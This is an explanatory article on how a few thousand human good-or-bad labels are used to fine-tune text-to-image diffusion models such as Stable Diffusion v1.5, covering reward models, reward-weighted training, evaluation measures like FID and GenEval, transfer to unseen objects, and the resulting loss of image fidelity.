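# How much a few thousand human labels teach a text-to-image model

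## How human labels change a text-to-image model, and how the change is measured

A text-to-image model makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Developers train it on a very large collection of captioned images, mostly from the web, so its pictures tend to resemble those in the collection. But users want the picture to show what they asked for, and a model asked for four green dogs may produce three dogs, one of them brown. Since 2023, researchers have tried to correct such faults by having people judge a model's images and then training the model a little further on those judgements. The smaller experiments used between about 500 and 30,000 judgements, while the best-known large one used 851,000.

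### From noise to picture

The models in these experiments are diffusion models. As Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026) explain in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, training corrupts real images and generation reverses the corruption. During training, the program adds random noise to a clean image in many small steps until almost only noise remains. A neural network, the denoiser, receives one of the noisy versions and learns to predict the noise in it. To make a new picture, the program starts from fresh noise, removes part of the noise the denoiser predicts, feeds the slightly cleaner result back in, and repeats this tens of times. Stable Diffusion, the family of open models used in most of the labelling experiments, runs these steps on a compressed version of the image (the latent), which takes much less computing. A decoder then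 expands the result into pixels.

A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers, which the denoiser takes as a second input at every step, so the same noise becomes a dog under one prompt and a teapot under another. With a sampler that adds no randomness of its own, the prompt and starting noise together determine the picture, and one prompt can produce different pictures from different starting noises. To isolate the effect of a single word, Yue and Vance (2026), in *Same Layout, Different Count*, kept the noise fixed and changed only the number in the prompt. In the three models they timed, number words had their effect in the first denoising steps. A person who judges a finished image sees only the result of all the steps. A label such as "three dogs, not four" doesn't identify which step went wrong, so every method of learning from labels has to divide responsibility for the error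 among the steps in some way.

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a small amount of new material, changing its weights, the hundreds of millions of numbers that determine its output. In its simplest form, all the weights of the denoiser can change, but some other parts of the model usually stay fixed. For example, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) froze the text encoder and trained only the diffusion part in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*.

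LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer numbers. It leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and learns a correction, so that the layer computes with W + BA, where B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. If W has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, it holds 1,048,576 numbers. With a rank of 8, B and A together hold 16,384, or 1.6% of that. A user can remove the correction, or weaken it by multiplying BA by a number between zero and one. Weakening it can also help when a model has adapted too far to its training signal. *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, a survey by Liu, Shao and colleagues first posted in 2024, reports that the developers of a fine-tuning method called DRaFT tried several remedies for this problem, and that scaling the LoRA correction worked better than stopping training early or penalising the drift.

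### Labels, and why their numbers are hard to compare

A label is one human judgement. A binary label marks a single image as good or bad for a given prompt. A preference pair is two images for the same prompt, with the one the rater preferred marked. Raters can also pick the best image in a batch or rank the whole batch. Lee and colleagues chose binary labels because their prompts specified a colour, a count or a background, so the criterion for a good image was fairly clear. They expected rankings to help more with artistic or open-ended requests.

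A binary label judges each image on its own, so a rater can mark every image of a scene as bad, though the model then has no good example to move towards. A pairwise label records only which of two images is better, even if both are bad. Each binary or pairwise label gives at most one bit of information. Picking the best of eight images gives up to three bits and implies seven pairwise comparisons, since the winner beats each of the others, but it doesn't show how the other seven rank.

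Suppose a rater labels 1,000 images from one prompt, calling 400 good and 600 bad. A researcher can match every good image with every bad one to get 240,000 preference pairs, but they still come from only 1,000 human judgements about one scene. These labels can teach a model a great deal about that scene and may teach it nothing about any other. If raters instead compare two images on each of 1,000 prompts, the same number of labels covers 2,000 images and 1,000 scenes. Each scene then has only one comparison, so no second label can correct a careless choice. The model gets only a little information about each scene, and this approach works only if the preferences have something in common across scenes.

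The dataset of Lee and colleagues lies between these extremes, with 27,528 images from about 2,700 prompts, or roughly ten images a prompt. Raters skipped about 5% of the images, leaving some 26,000 labeled. Timing also complicates comparisons of label counts. Offline labels concern images collected before training, while online labels concern images the model makes as it trains, so they address the faults it still has. A study that uses a published reward model also relies on the labels that trained it, even if its own raters gave few.

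### Two routes from labels to weights

One route goes through a reward model, a network that learns to predict how people would judge an image for a given prompt. For binary labels it can simply learn to output 1 for good and 0 for bad. For preference pairs most researchers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two images for the same prompt, the probability that a rater prefers A is

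P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

Suppose the scores are 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B. The difference is 1, and the formula predicts that about 73 raters in 100 would choose A. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices more probable. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability predicted for the recorded choice. If the rater chose A, the loss is 0.31 and the scores change little. If the rater chose B, the loss is 1.31 and the scores change much more. The formula uses only the difference, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction. The reward model can therefore rank images for a prompt, but it has no built-in threshold for an acceptable image. The formula also assumes that all raters share a single scale of merit, apart from random error.

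The next step is to change the image model so that its pictures score higher. Liu and colleagues sort the methods into three main groups. In reward-weighted fine-tuning, the model trains on its own images as ordinary training data, giving more influence to those that scored well. Reinforcement learning treats each denoising step as a decision and gives the reward when the picture is finished. The third group requires a differentiable reward model, which makes it possible to calculate directly how each of the image model's weights affects the score and adjust that weight accordingly.

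All three can go too far. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for people, and an image model that trains against it for long enough finds pictures that score well and look distorted or absurd. Liu and colleagues describe a regular course: real quality rises at first and then falls as the model moves away from its starting point. For this reason many methods keep a reference model, a frozen copy of the original, and maximise

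average reward − β × KL(fine-tuned model, reference model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the fine-tuned model's output probabilities have moved from those of the reference, and β sets the price of moving. A high β protects the old abilities and limits what the labels can change.

The other method skips the reward model and trains the image model directly on people's choices. The image model becomes more likely, relative to the reference model, to produce the preferred image of each pair, and less likely to produce the rejected one. This is usually called direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Diffusion-DPO is its best-known version for images, and a related method, Diffusion-KTO, accepts binary labels. The training is simpler and tends to be more stable, but it depends heavily on which images people happened to label. Liu and colleagues say one of its main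 weaknesses is its sensitivity to a mismatch between those images and the model's current output.

A reward model may be a good choice when the label set is small. Liu and colleagues cite theoretical work according to which this approach needs fewer samples when judging outputs is easier to learn than producing them. Colour and count seem to meet this condition, since recognising three dogs is easier than drawing them. A few thousand labels might then be enough to train a reward model, which can score any number of further images without more human labelling. The argument is weaker for taste, which is itself hard to judge.

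### Measuring what a model gained

The most direct measure is the human win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters prefer the fine-tuned model's image to the original's. Lee and colleagues showed raters two anonymous sets of images for the same prompt, allowed ties, and collected nine votes on each comparison. Win rates are expensive to collect, and small samples make them noisy. With 120 comparisons, a win rate of 60% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. Raters also disagree with each other. In *GenEval*, Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) found that pairs of annotators agreed 88% of the time on whether an image was correct, although the prompts were as plain as "a photo of three apples". A win rate is also relative, so a model that draws the right number of objects in only 20% of images can beat one that does so in 10%.

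Researchers who want an automatic measure often use the CLIP score. CLIP is a network from OpenAI that maps images and captions into a common numerical space, and the score is the cosine similarity between the image's position and the prompt's. It is good at detecting whether an image shows the right general subject, but bad at checking details. GenEval is stricter, using an object detector to count objects and a classifier to identify their colours. Ghosh and colleagues found that, on counting prompts, the detector agreed with human judgements 22 percentage points more often than the CLIP score did.

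However, GenEval's detector is less accurate on images from newer models. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) had people re-judge the GenEval images of eight models. For the oldest two, the automatic score was within about three points of the human one. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a Google model from 2025, the automatic score was 75.4 and the human score was 93.1, because the detector had learned from ordinary photographs and failed to recognise objects in newer models' images. *EPIC* (2026) reports a similar check on counting, in which GPT-5.5 reviewed 41 images that the GenEval judge had marked wrong and marked 35 of them right. GenEval scores are therefore fairly reliable for models from 2022 and 2023, but less so for comparisons across years.

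Automatic preference scores such as PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward come from published reward models that predict how much people will like an image overall. Ghosh and colleagues object that these scores combine beauty, realism and prompt alignment into one number, so a rise does not show which of these improved. The scores also reflect the tastes of the people who supplied the preferences, who were 57 paid annotators for HPSv2 and people who chose to use one web application for PickScore. The scores are least reliable when the model being tested was trained on preferences from the same source. A model trained on Pick-a-Pic choices should do well on PickScore, which was also trained on Pick-a-Pic, and human raters may see less improvement than the score suggests.

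### Measuring what it lost

A model can improve on its labelled task while getting worse in other ways, so evaluations need to measure those too. *EvalGIM* (2024), a software library for testing image generators, measures consistency with the prompt, diversity and realism separately to show the trade-offs between them.

The oldest of the common measures is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. A program passes a large set of real images and a large set of generated ones through an image-recognition network, and summarises each set by the mean μ and the covariance Σ of the network's features:

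FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

A lower FID is better, and identical sets of images score zero. The prompt isn't part of the calculation, so a model that draws a beautiful cat for every request for a dog is penalized only to the extent that this changes the overall mix of images. Ugly images raise FID, and so do attractive images that are all alike, so the score doesn't distinguish poor quality from lack of variety. A model also scores better when its images resemble the real images the tester chose, but raters may prefer something else.

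In a fidelity vote, people choose which image looks more natural and free of defects, whatever the prompt. The main weakness of these votes is that raters find it hard to judge an image's quality separately from how well it matches the prompt. For this reason, Kamath and colleagues asked raters about both, even though they needed only the answers on alignment. Their instructions include a picture of two dogs, one with two faces, which matches the prompt "two dogs" but fails on quality.

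Measuring diversity requires comparing images generated from the same prompt. Pairwise image distance is the average distance between every two images in a network's feature space; ten images give 45 pairs. If the average falls, the model's images have become more alike. Values computed with different networks aren't comparable, and errors raise the average just as welcome variety does. For example, a mangled dog is far from a normal one, so a model that stops generating mangled dogs will seem less diverse.

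### Three tests of generalisation

The prompts on which a model improves matter as much as the size of the improvement. The easiest test reuses a labelled prompt with new starting noise, so that the model generates new images. Passing shows that the model did more than memorise particular pictures, but a model that learned from labels on one scene can pass perfectly without improving on any other prompt.

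A harder test applies a known attribute to an "unseen" object, meaning one absent from the labels. The labels of Lee and colleagues included dogs in various numbers and colours but no tigers, and one of their test prompts is for four tigers in a field. The original model was pre-trained on images of tigers and could already draw them, so the prompt tests whether the model can apply what it learned about "four" from the labels to tigers.

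The hardest test is a new kind of prompt, with neither the objects nor the type of request among the labels. Lee and colleagues used an oil painting of sunflowers. After training on colours, counts and backgrounds, the model still made reasonable paintings. This supports the claim that training made the model no worse on such a prompt, but not that it made the model better, which would be transfer.

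### Stable Diffusion v1.5, SDXL and the generators of 2026

Most of the labelling experiments started from Stable Diffusion v1.5, an open model released in October 2022. Several later ones used SDXL, a larger successor released in July 2023 that makes images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Both models were weak on the points that raters tend to check. On the GenEval benchmark, v1.5 gave a single object the right colour in 76% of images and SDXL in 85%. When a prompt asked for between two and four objects, v1.5 drew the right number in 35% of images and SDXL in 39%. When a prompt asked for two objects in two different colours, v1.5 succeeded in 6% of images and SDXL in 23%.

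Current generators have nearly exhausted that test. By the human verdicts of Kamath and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 96.7% of the GenEval prompts right in late 2025, with the help of a language model's more detailed rewording, while SDXL got 56.6% without it. They then built a harder set, GenEval 2, with up to three objects in a prompt, counts from two to seven, and 18 attributes that include colours, materials and patterns. Human judges gave these shares of correct attributes and counts:

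| Model | Year | Attributes right | Counts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 2023 | 42.4% | 28.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2024 | 70.3% | 52.2% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 2024 | 68.3% | 55.6% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 85.6% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 2025 | 91.4% | 70.1% |

The experiments on v1.5 thus date from a time when a request for three apples failed about two times in three. A gain of twenty points over that baseline would not predict a similar gain on a model that seldom makes the mistake. Some newer models also do better than the 2025 models in the table. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators scored 18 generators for prompt alignment on a more demanding set of prompts. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 averaged 8.96 out of ten, and the original Qwen-Image averaged 3.04.

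Models now have little trouble with common colour words on single objects, but *GenColorBench* (2025), with prompts for more than 400 colours, found large differences between models on precise shades. Counting has improved up to about ten objects and remains poor beyond that. Yue and Vance had people count the objects in images from five open models, including SDXL and Qwen-Image. When asked for 12 to 30 objects, the models produced the exact number in between 0% and 21% of images. *NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) measured how close nine systems came to requests for up to 100 objects and found that accuracy fell steeply for every system as the number grew, though its OpenAI images date from early 2025 and come from the older DALL-E 3.

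The newest commercial models have not closed this gap. In *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) assembled prompts that they expected current systems to fail, such as scenes with 35 objects or an exact angle. In the quantity and precision section, Google's Nano Banana Pro met every requirement in 17.1% of the scorable tasks, and GPT-Image-2.5 in 13.2%. GPT-6 Astra, a language model that wrote a program to draw each picture, did so in 40.8%. More training on examples may not fix this either. Yue and Vance fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on counted crowds, but past ten objects, a larger number in the prompt still did not reliably produce a larger crowd.

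## 27,528 good-or-bad labels on colour, count and background: training and gains

In February 2023, Lee and colleagues at Google Research and the University of California, Berkeley published an experiment on Stable Diffusion v1.5, which had been released four months earlier. They had people judge its images for colour, count and background, trained a reward model on those judgements, and then trained the image model on its own pictures, giving more weight to the ones that scored well. They avoided reinforcement learning, which they thought might give better results but would need much more tuning.

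### The prompts and the labels

Each of the 2,774 prompts combines one of 25 objects, such as a dog, apple, clock or airplane, with one or more attributes. The attributes are nine colours (red, yellow, green, blue, black, pink, purple, white and brown), the numbers one to six, and eight backgrounds (forest, city, moon, field, sea, table, desert and San Francisco). Some prompts specify one attribute, such as "a dog on the moon", and others several, such as "five white dogs in the city". Lee and colleagues left five of the objects (bear, tiger, rabbit, rose and wolf) out of the labels to use them in the final test.

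Stable Diffusion v1.5 generated either 60 or 6 images for each prompt. Judging by the totals, it probably generated 60 for each prompt with one attribute and 6 for each combination, which would mean about 200 single-attribute prompts and 2,500 combined ones. Two people labelled the images, viewing three from the same prompt at a time. They marked each as good or bad according to whether it matched the prompt, and skipped the ones they found hard to judge.

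| Category | Images | Good | Bad | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 6,480 | 34.4% | 61.0% | 4.6% |
| Colour | 3,480 | 70.4% | 20.8% | 8.8% |
| Background | 2,400 | 66.9% | 33.1% | 0.0% |
| Combination | 15,168 | 35.8% | 59.9% | 4.3% |

The paper gives 46.5% as the overall share of good images, but its figures for each category average about 42.6% when weighted by category size.

Excluding skipped images, the model got the colour right 77% of the time and the number right 36% of the time. The GenEval benchmark later gave almost the same figures for this model, 76% and 35%, although it used different prompts and an automatic judge. The two labellers therefore seem to have applied ordinary standards. Counting was the model's main weakness, so labels had the most room to help there.

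The combined prompts supply 55% of the images, but a bad label on one of these images doesn't show what was wrong. If a rater rejects "five white dogs in the city", the fault could be the number, the colour or the city. About 9,100 of the labels are ambiguous in this way. A network can still learn from them by comparing many of them, and the simple prompts help because they test each attribute alone.

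### Training a network to predict the labels

The reward model takes an image and a prompt and returns a score between 0 and 1. Most of it is CLIP, the network behind the CLIP score, which turns the image and the prompt into two lists of numbers (embeddings). A small network with two layers of 1,024 units turns the combined list into the score, with a final sigmoid function to keep it in range. Lee and colleagues trained only the small network, on about 23,000 of the labelled images, and kept the rest for validation. The reward model didn't have to learn from the labels what a dog or a forest looks like, because CLIP had already learned that from captioned images on the web.

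The main training loss is the squared difference between score and label:

average of (y − r(x, z))²

Here x is the image, z the prompt, r the score, and y the label (1 for good, 0 for bad). If a rater called an image good, the loss is 0.09 for a score of 0.7 and 0.64 for a score of 0.2.

Lee and colleagues then added an auxiliary task that needs no further labels. For every image with a good label, a program writes several false prompts by changing the words. An image that a rater accepted as a red dog gets the false prompts "blue dog", "green dog" and so on. The reward model scores the image against the true prompt and all the false ones, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

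P(prompt i) = exp(r(x, zᵢ)/T) / Σⱼ exp(r(x, zⱼ)/T)

The temperature T, set to 2, controls how strongly differences in score affect the probabilities. The loss for this task is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true prompt, and it is added to the squared error with a weight of 0.5.

Suppose an image scores 0.9 for the true prompt, a red dog, and 0.3 for the only false prompt, a blue dog. The true prompt gets a probability of 57%, and the loss is 0.55. Even with scores of 1 and 0, which are as far apart as scores can be, the probability would be only 62%. The auxiliary loss therefore never gets close to zero, and training keeps pushing the scores for true and false prompts further apart.

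The task produces more training examples from each human label. If a person confirms that an image shows a red dog, then it doesn't show a blue one, and the program can write as many such negative examples as it needs. The task also forces the network to compare the image with the words. Without it, a network could reduce its squared error substantially by learning that colour prompts usually succeed and count prompts usually fail, without using the image.

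Lee and colleagues tested the reward model on pairs of new images made from the same prompt, checking whether it gave the higher score to the image that people preferred. It was more accurate than the CLIP score, both on seen prompts and on prompts with unseen objects, and removing the auxiliary task made it less accurate on both. On unseen prompts it was right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Lee and colleagues concluded that they might need a larger and more varied set of labels, since one wrong ordering in five adds a lot of noise to the next stage.

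They also trained the reward model with half as many images per prompt, and its accuracy fell on both kinds of prompt. They took this as evidence that both the amount and the diversity of labels matter. However, they kept every prompt, so the test shows the effect of having fewer images of the same scenes. It doesn't show whether, for a fixed number of labels, many prompts with few images each work better than few prompts with many images each.

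The 80% is an average, and the reward model may well have been less reliable on counts. For the follow-up paper *DPOK*, an overlapping team (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) collected the same kind of labels and tested published scoring models on them. The CLIP score matched people's judgements on 82% of colour pairs but only 66% of count pairs. ImageReward, trained on a large general collection of human judgements, matched them on 86% and 74%. The reward model of Lee and colleagues uses CLIP's embeddings, so it was probably also somewhat less reliable on counts.

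### Weighting the model's own images

The next step uses the scores to change the image model. Lee and colleagues minimised this loss:

average over model images of [−r(x, z) · log p(x | z)] + β × average over pre-training images of [−log p(x | z)]

Here p(x | z) is the probability that the image model produces image x from prompt z. The first term is ordinary training on the model's own pictures, except that each picture is weighted by its score r. The second term continues the model's original training on captioned images from the web, and β sets its weight.

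A diffusion model doesn't give log p(x | z) directly, so the training replaces the first part of the loss with the reward times the denoiser's squared error on a noisy copy of the image. Fan and colleagues derive this substitution for a loss of this form.

For the prompt "two green dogs", an image of two green dogs might have a reward of 0.9, and an image of a single brown dog a reward of 0.1. If the denoiser's squared error is 0.20 on both, they contribute 0.18 and 0.02 to the loss. Both contributions are positive, so each one shrinks as the denoiser gets better at reproducing that image. The model is therefore still trained to imitate the brown dog, but with one-ninth the weight of the good image.

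Suppose that 40 of 100 images for a prompt are good, and that the reward model gives every good image 0.9 and every bad one 0.1. With these scores as weights, the good images total 36 and the bad ones 6, so good images make up 86% of the weighted set. A model that reproduced this set perfectly would go from 40% to 86% correct. These weights multiply the odds of a good image by nine, the ratio of 0.9 to 0.1. If only 5 of the 100 images are good, such a model would reach 32%. If none are good, all the images have the same low weight, and the model trains only on its own mistakes.

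The prompts the model handles worst have the least influence on training, because fewer of their images are good and the loss doesn't correct for this. With the same two reward values, 100 images from a typical colour prompt have a total weight of about 72, while 100 from a typical count prompt have a total weight of about 39.

The sigmoid keeps the weights from going negative, so bad images have little effect on the loss, and training never pushes the model directly away from them. They become rarer because probabilities must add up to one, so making good images more likely makes others less likely. But the training doesn't use the fact that a particular image is wrong, or how it differs from a right one. Over half the labels were "bad", so this stage discards considerable information, although the reward model did learn from those labels.

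Negative weights would be a risky fix. With a weight of −0.8, the loss would fall without limit as the denoiser's predictions got worse. Fan and colleagues had this problem when they trained with ImageReward, which can give scores below zero. They added a constant to every score and set any remaining negative weights to zero, and they report that training could fail without this step.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, class the method of Lee's group as training on positive data alone, and argue that it can't make effective use of the negative data. In their own experiments on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a newer model, training on good images alone led to collapse. Their alternative avoids runaway errors by defining two linked versions of the model, one that should fit the good images and one that should fit the bad ones, and moving the real model towards the first and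 away from the second. That raised the GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 training steps, with an automatic judge in place of human labels. (The starting score is so low because they turned off guidance, a standard technique that strengthens the influence of the prompt.)

Lee and colleagues' model had no such collapse, perhaps because they mixed in so much other material. Besides the labelled images, they used 16,000 unlabelled images from the model, weighted by the reward model. For the second part of the loss, they used 625,000 images from LAION-5B, a large collection of captioned web images, selected by a program that predicts how attractive an image is. This continued training on web images serves the same purpose as a reference model in other methods. Each of the 10,000 updates used 256 of the model's own images and 256 from the web, so on average the training used each of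 the model's own images about 60 times and each web image about four times.

The original model's average reward on the 120 prompts of the final test was 0.43. Training on the labelled images alone raised this to 0.69, and adding the unlabelled ones, which the reward model could score without further human labelling, raised it to 0.79. Adding the web images, which were meant to protect image quality as measured by FID, left the average at 0.79. However, the same reward model also set the training weights, so these averages would also rise if the image model had learned to produce images that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Human ratings are a better test because they don't depend on the reward model.

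### What the raters preferred

For the human evaluation, Lee and colleagues used 60 seen prompts and 60 prompts with unseen objects. For each prompt, the nine raters compared four images from the original model with four from the fine-tuned one, and voted separately on alignment and fidelity.

On half of the prompts, at least seven of the nine raters preferred the fine-tuned model for prompt alignment. The improvement of up to 47% in the paper's summary seems to be the share of prompts the fine-tuned model won by that margin minus the share it lost by that margin, so it doesn't mean that errors fell by 47%.

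The individual votes on alignment divide as follows, with ties making up the rest:

| Attribute | Seen: fine-tuned model wins | Seen: original wins | Unseen: fine-tuned model wins | Unseen: original wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 58.9% ± 19.5 | 10.0% ± 7.1 | 57.2% ± 8.5 | 14.4% ± 9.6 |
| Count | 69.4% ± 6.8 | 11.7% ± 5.3 | 69.4% ± 16.1 | 8.3% ± 2.4 |
| Background | 53.3% ± 13.3 | 14.4% ± 6.4 | 55.6% ± 9.6 | 11.1% ± 9.9 |

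Raters preferred the fine-tuned model to the original far more often than the reverse in every row. Excluding ties, they chose it about eight or nine times out of ten. Counting improved most, as expected, since the labels showed that the original model failed most often there. The original was usually right already on colours and backgrounds, and raters declared more ties for these, around 30% compared with 20% for counts.

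The gains on seen and unseen prompts are almost identical, which is the main evidence that the model learned something about the attributes themselves. This evidence is imprecise because each percentage is based on 180 votes, from nine raters judging 20 prompts. The paper doesn't explain its ± figures, which are probably the variation between raters. They range from 7 to 20 points for the fine-tuned model's wins, while the largest difference between seen and unseen prompts is 2.3 points. The experiment can rule out a complete loss of the gain on new objects, but it could easily have missed a moderate drop.

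The two groups of prompts also differ in ways besides familiarity. The seen test objects were a dog, a donut, a cake, a vase and an apple, while the unseen ones were four mammals and a rose. A pink tiger and a pink donut are not equally hard to draw, so a difference in difficulty could hide a loss from unfamiliarity, or the reverse. Some of the unseen count prompts also specify a colour, such as "two brown bears", which the seen ones don't.

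Lee and colleagues show sample images of groups of three, four and five wolves, and note that the fine-tuned model's counts are not always right. Nobody counted the objects in all the test images before and after training, so the 69.4% win rate can't be converted into an accuracy.

### Would a different training method have gained more?

Fan and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning improves a model more than a weighted loss similar to the one above, given the same reward. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on one prompt at a time, including "A green colored rabbit" and "Four wolves in the park", and used ImageReward scores as the reward. The weighted-loss version trained on 20,000 images made in advance by the original model, while the reinforcement learning version trained on 20,000 images that it made during training. Both scored better than the original on the trained prompts,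 but the reinforcement learning version scored higher, and eight raters preferred it on alignment and image quality.

They attribute this to where the training images come from. The weighted loss uses a fixed set, so the model can only imitate the best of what the original produced, and the reward model never scores images from the updated model. In online training, the updated model generates the next images, so the reward model can correct new faults and move the model further from where it started.

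*Flow-GRPO* (2025) compares its reinforcement learning method for newer image models with several simpler ways of using the same rewards. Training on the best image of each group improved the model over time, and so did a form of DPO, but reward-weighted training did not. This suggests that the 27,528 labels of Lee and colleagues might have achieved more with a different loss. It doesn't show that their method failed, because the version tested had no pre-training images and set its weights by a different formula.

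### Five new objects, but no new colours or numbers

The gains on labelled attributes transferred to five new objects. The labels had already covered all the test colours (red, green, pink, blue and black), backgrounds (the moon, the sea, the city and the forest) and numbers. The new objects also weren't very different from the old ones. Raters had labelled dogs, cats, lions and horses, and four of the five new objects were other mammals. The experiment doesn't show whether labels on red and green would help with orange, or whether labels on up to six objects would help with seven.

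Later experiments tested some of this and measured accuracy directly, though without human labels. In each one an object detector decided whether an image was correct, and the model trained on its verdicts. *Flow-GRPO* used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) adapted the method to FUDOKI, a model that generates images as discrete codes. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, ran a much shorter training on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with 14,000 images. All three divided the 80 object classes of GenEval into 60 for training and 20 for testing. On the 20 unseen classes, the share of correct images changed as follows:

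| Experiment | Counting, before and after | Colours, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| *Flow-GRPO* | 53% → 86% | 87% → 97% |
| *dFlowGRPO* | 66% → 82% | 72% → 79% |
| Zhang and Liu, short run | 55% → 65% | 72% → 79% |

These results make the transfer in the 2023 experiment more believable, because they show the same pattern with more objects and a direct measure of correctness. The short run, the closest in size to the 23,000 labels that trained the reward model, gained ten points on counting and seven on colours. These gains are at best a rough guide to what the labels achieved on v1.5, since the model, method and judge were all different.

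Numbers that were not in the training prompts were harder. *Flow-GRPO* trained a model on prompts for two, three and four objects, then tested it on prompts for five or six. The share of correct images rose from 13% to 48%, so some of what the model learned about small numbers carried over to larger ones, but it still failed more than half the time. Nobody has run this test with human labels on the dataset of Lee and colleagues, which already includes five and six.

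*Curriculum Group Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that a refinement of this kind of training brings Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to 96% on GenEval's counting prompts and 94% on its colour prompts. The size of the 2023 gains is therefore mostly of historical interest, but how they spread to other objects still matters.

Zhang and Liu offer an explanation for that spread. They generated 32 images per prompt before and after the full Flow-GRPO training, and asked how many attempts the original model would need to match one attempt by the trained model. It needed eight for counting and five for colours. Given 32 attempts, the original produced at least one correct image on 99% of the counting prompts and 96% of the colour prompts. Most of the gain on these tasks came from producing correct images more often, which they call sharpening, and very little came from producing images the original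 could not.

Sharpening needed little variety in the training prompts. The counting part of the training used 160 different prompts, and accuracy on counting prompts outside the training set rose from 55% to 94%. In separate controlled runs, sharpening also appeared early and extended to unseen objects. The proposed explanation is that all prompts share the same weights, so a change that favours correct images of one object can also favour correct images of another.

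Results differed for prompts that asked for a particular arrangement of objects, such as a cup to the left of an umbrella. After the full training, the model solved many of these prompts that the original model had failed in all 32 attempts. In a run devoted to such prompts, this kind of gain barely appeared after 26,000 images and became substantial only after 44,000 to 78,000. It came faster for objects in the training prompts than for unseen ones.

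The weighted loss of Lee and colleagues looks well suited to sharpening, because it makes the better images among the model's existing output more frequent. This would explain why fewer than 30,000 labels were enough for a visible gain, and why that gain was about as large on tigers as on dogs. For a prompt such as "six wolves", however, v1.5 may have produced hardly any correct images. There would then have been few good examples to reinforce, and any improvement would have had to come mainly from labels on other prompts.

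## What the colour, count and background training cost in image quality

Lee and colleagues write in their paper's summary that the gain in alignment came with "mildly degraded image fidelity". They measured fidelity with FID, which got clearly worse, and with the votes of nine raters, who were close to evenly divided, so the size of the loss in fidelity depends on the measure.

### FID with each set of training images

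Lee and colleagues calculated FID on the validation images of MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions. They picked one caption at random for each photograph, which gave them 40,504 prompts, and compared the models' images with the photographs. The captions have no connection with the labelled prompts, so the result shows what the training did to requests in general. They repeated the measurement on two models that had trained on less material:

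| Training images | FID (lower is better) | Average reward on the 120 test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.97 | 0.43 |
| Labelled images only | 26.59 | 0.69 |
| Labelled images and 16,000 unlabelled ones | 21.02 | 0.79 |
| The same, and 625,000 web images | 16.76 | 0.79 |

Training on the labelled images alone nearly doubled FID. These images show only 20 kinds of object in a few simple settings. Lee and colleagues attribute the increase to overfitting, meaning that the model learned the peculiarities of these pictures along with their colours and counts. Its samples for prompts such as "Three wolves in the forest" are visibly poor.

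The 16,000 unlabelled images removed 44% of the increase. They probably added few new subjects, since the model made them from the same kind of prompt, but they reduced repetition. If the number of updates stayed the same, training used each image about 60 times instead of more than 90.

The web images removed another 34%. They cover far more subjects than the labelled prompts, and many are photographs, like the images in MS-COCO. The final model was still 2.8 points, or 20%, worse than the original. Part of that gap may come from a change of style, because a program chose the web images for attractiveness, while MS-COCO consists largely of ordinary snapshots. Lee and colleagues didn't test the web images without the unlabelled ones, so the table doesn't show whether both were necessary.

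The reward column comes from the reward model used in training. The last two models have the same average reward, although their FID differs by more than four points, so anyone who tracks only the reward can miss a loss of quality.

Training too long against such a score can harm alignment as well as fidelity. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*, found this when they trained Stable Diffusion v2.1 against published reward models. They also compared reward model scores with people's judgements of 27,500 images as good or bad. On counting prompts, ImageReward ranked a correct image above an incorrect one only 66% of the time, and PickScore 73%. Their remedy compares true and false prompts, as in the auxiliary task of Lee and colleagues, but does so at scoring time. Applying it to ImageReward and PickScore combined raised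 the figure to 81%.

### Why the raters' votes look better than FID

The raters who compared the two models on alignment also voted on fidelity. Lee and colleagues report these shares, with ties making up the rest:

| Attribute | Seen: fine-tuned model wins | Seen: original wins | Unseen: fine-tuned model wins | Unseen: original wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 53.9% ± 39.4 | 28.3% ± 24.0 | 39.4% ± 24.7 | 38.9% ± 9.7 |
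| Count | 42.2% ± 36.4 | 37.2% ± 23.6 | 42.8% ± 31.8 | 36.7% ± 9.1 |
| Background | 43.9% ± 31.0 | 39.4% ± 17.1 | 46.1% ± 28.5 | 35.6% ± 13.6 |

The fine-tuned model is ahead in every row, by 45% to 36% on average. But Lee and colleagues base their conclusion on the prompts where at least seven of the nine raters agreed, and they report a small loss there, with the original model preferred on 15% of prompts and the fine-tuned model on 10%. That is 18 of the 120 prompts against 12, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

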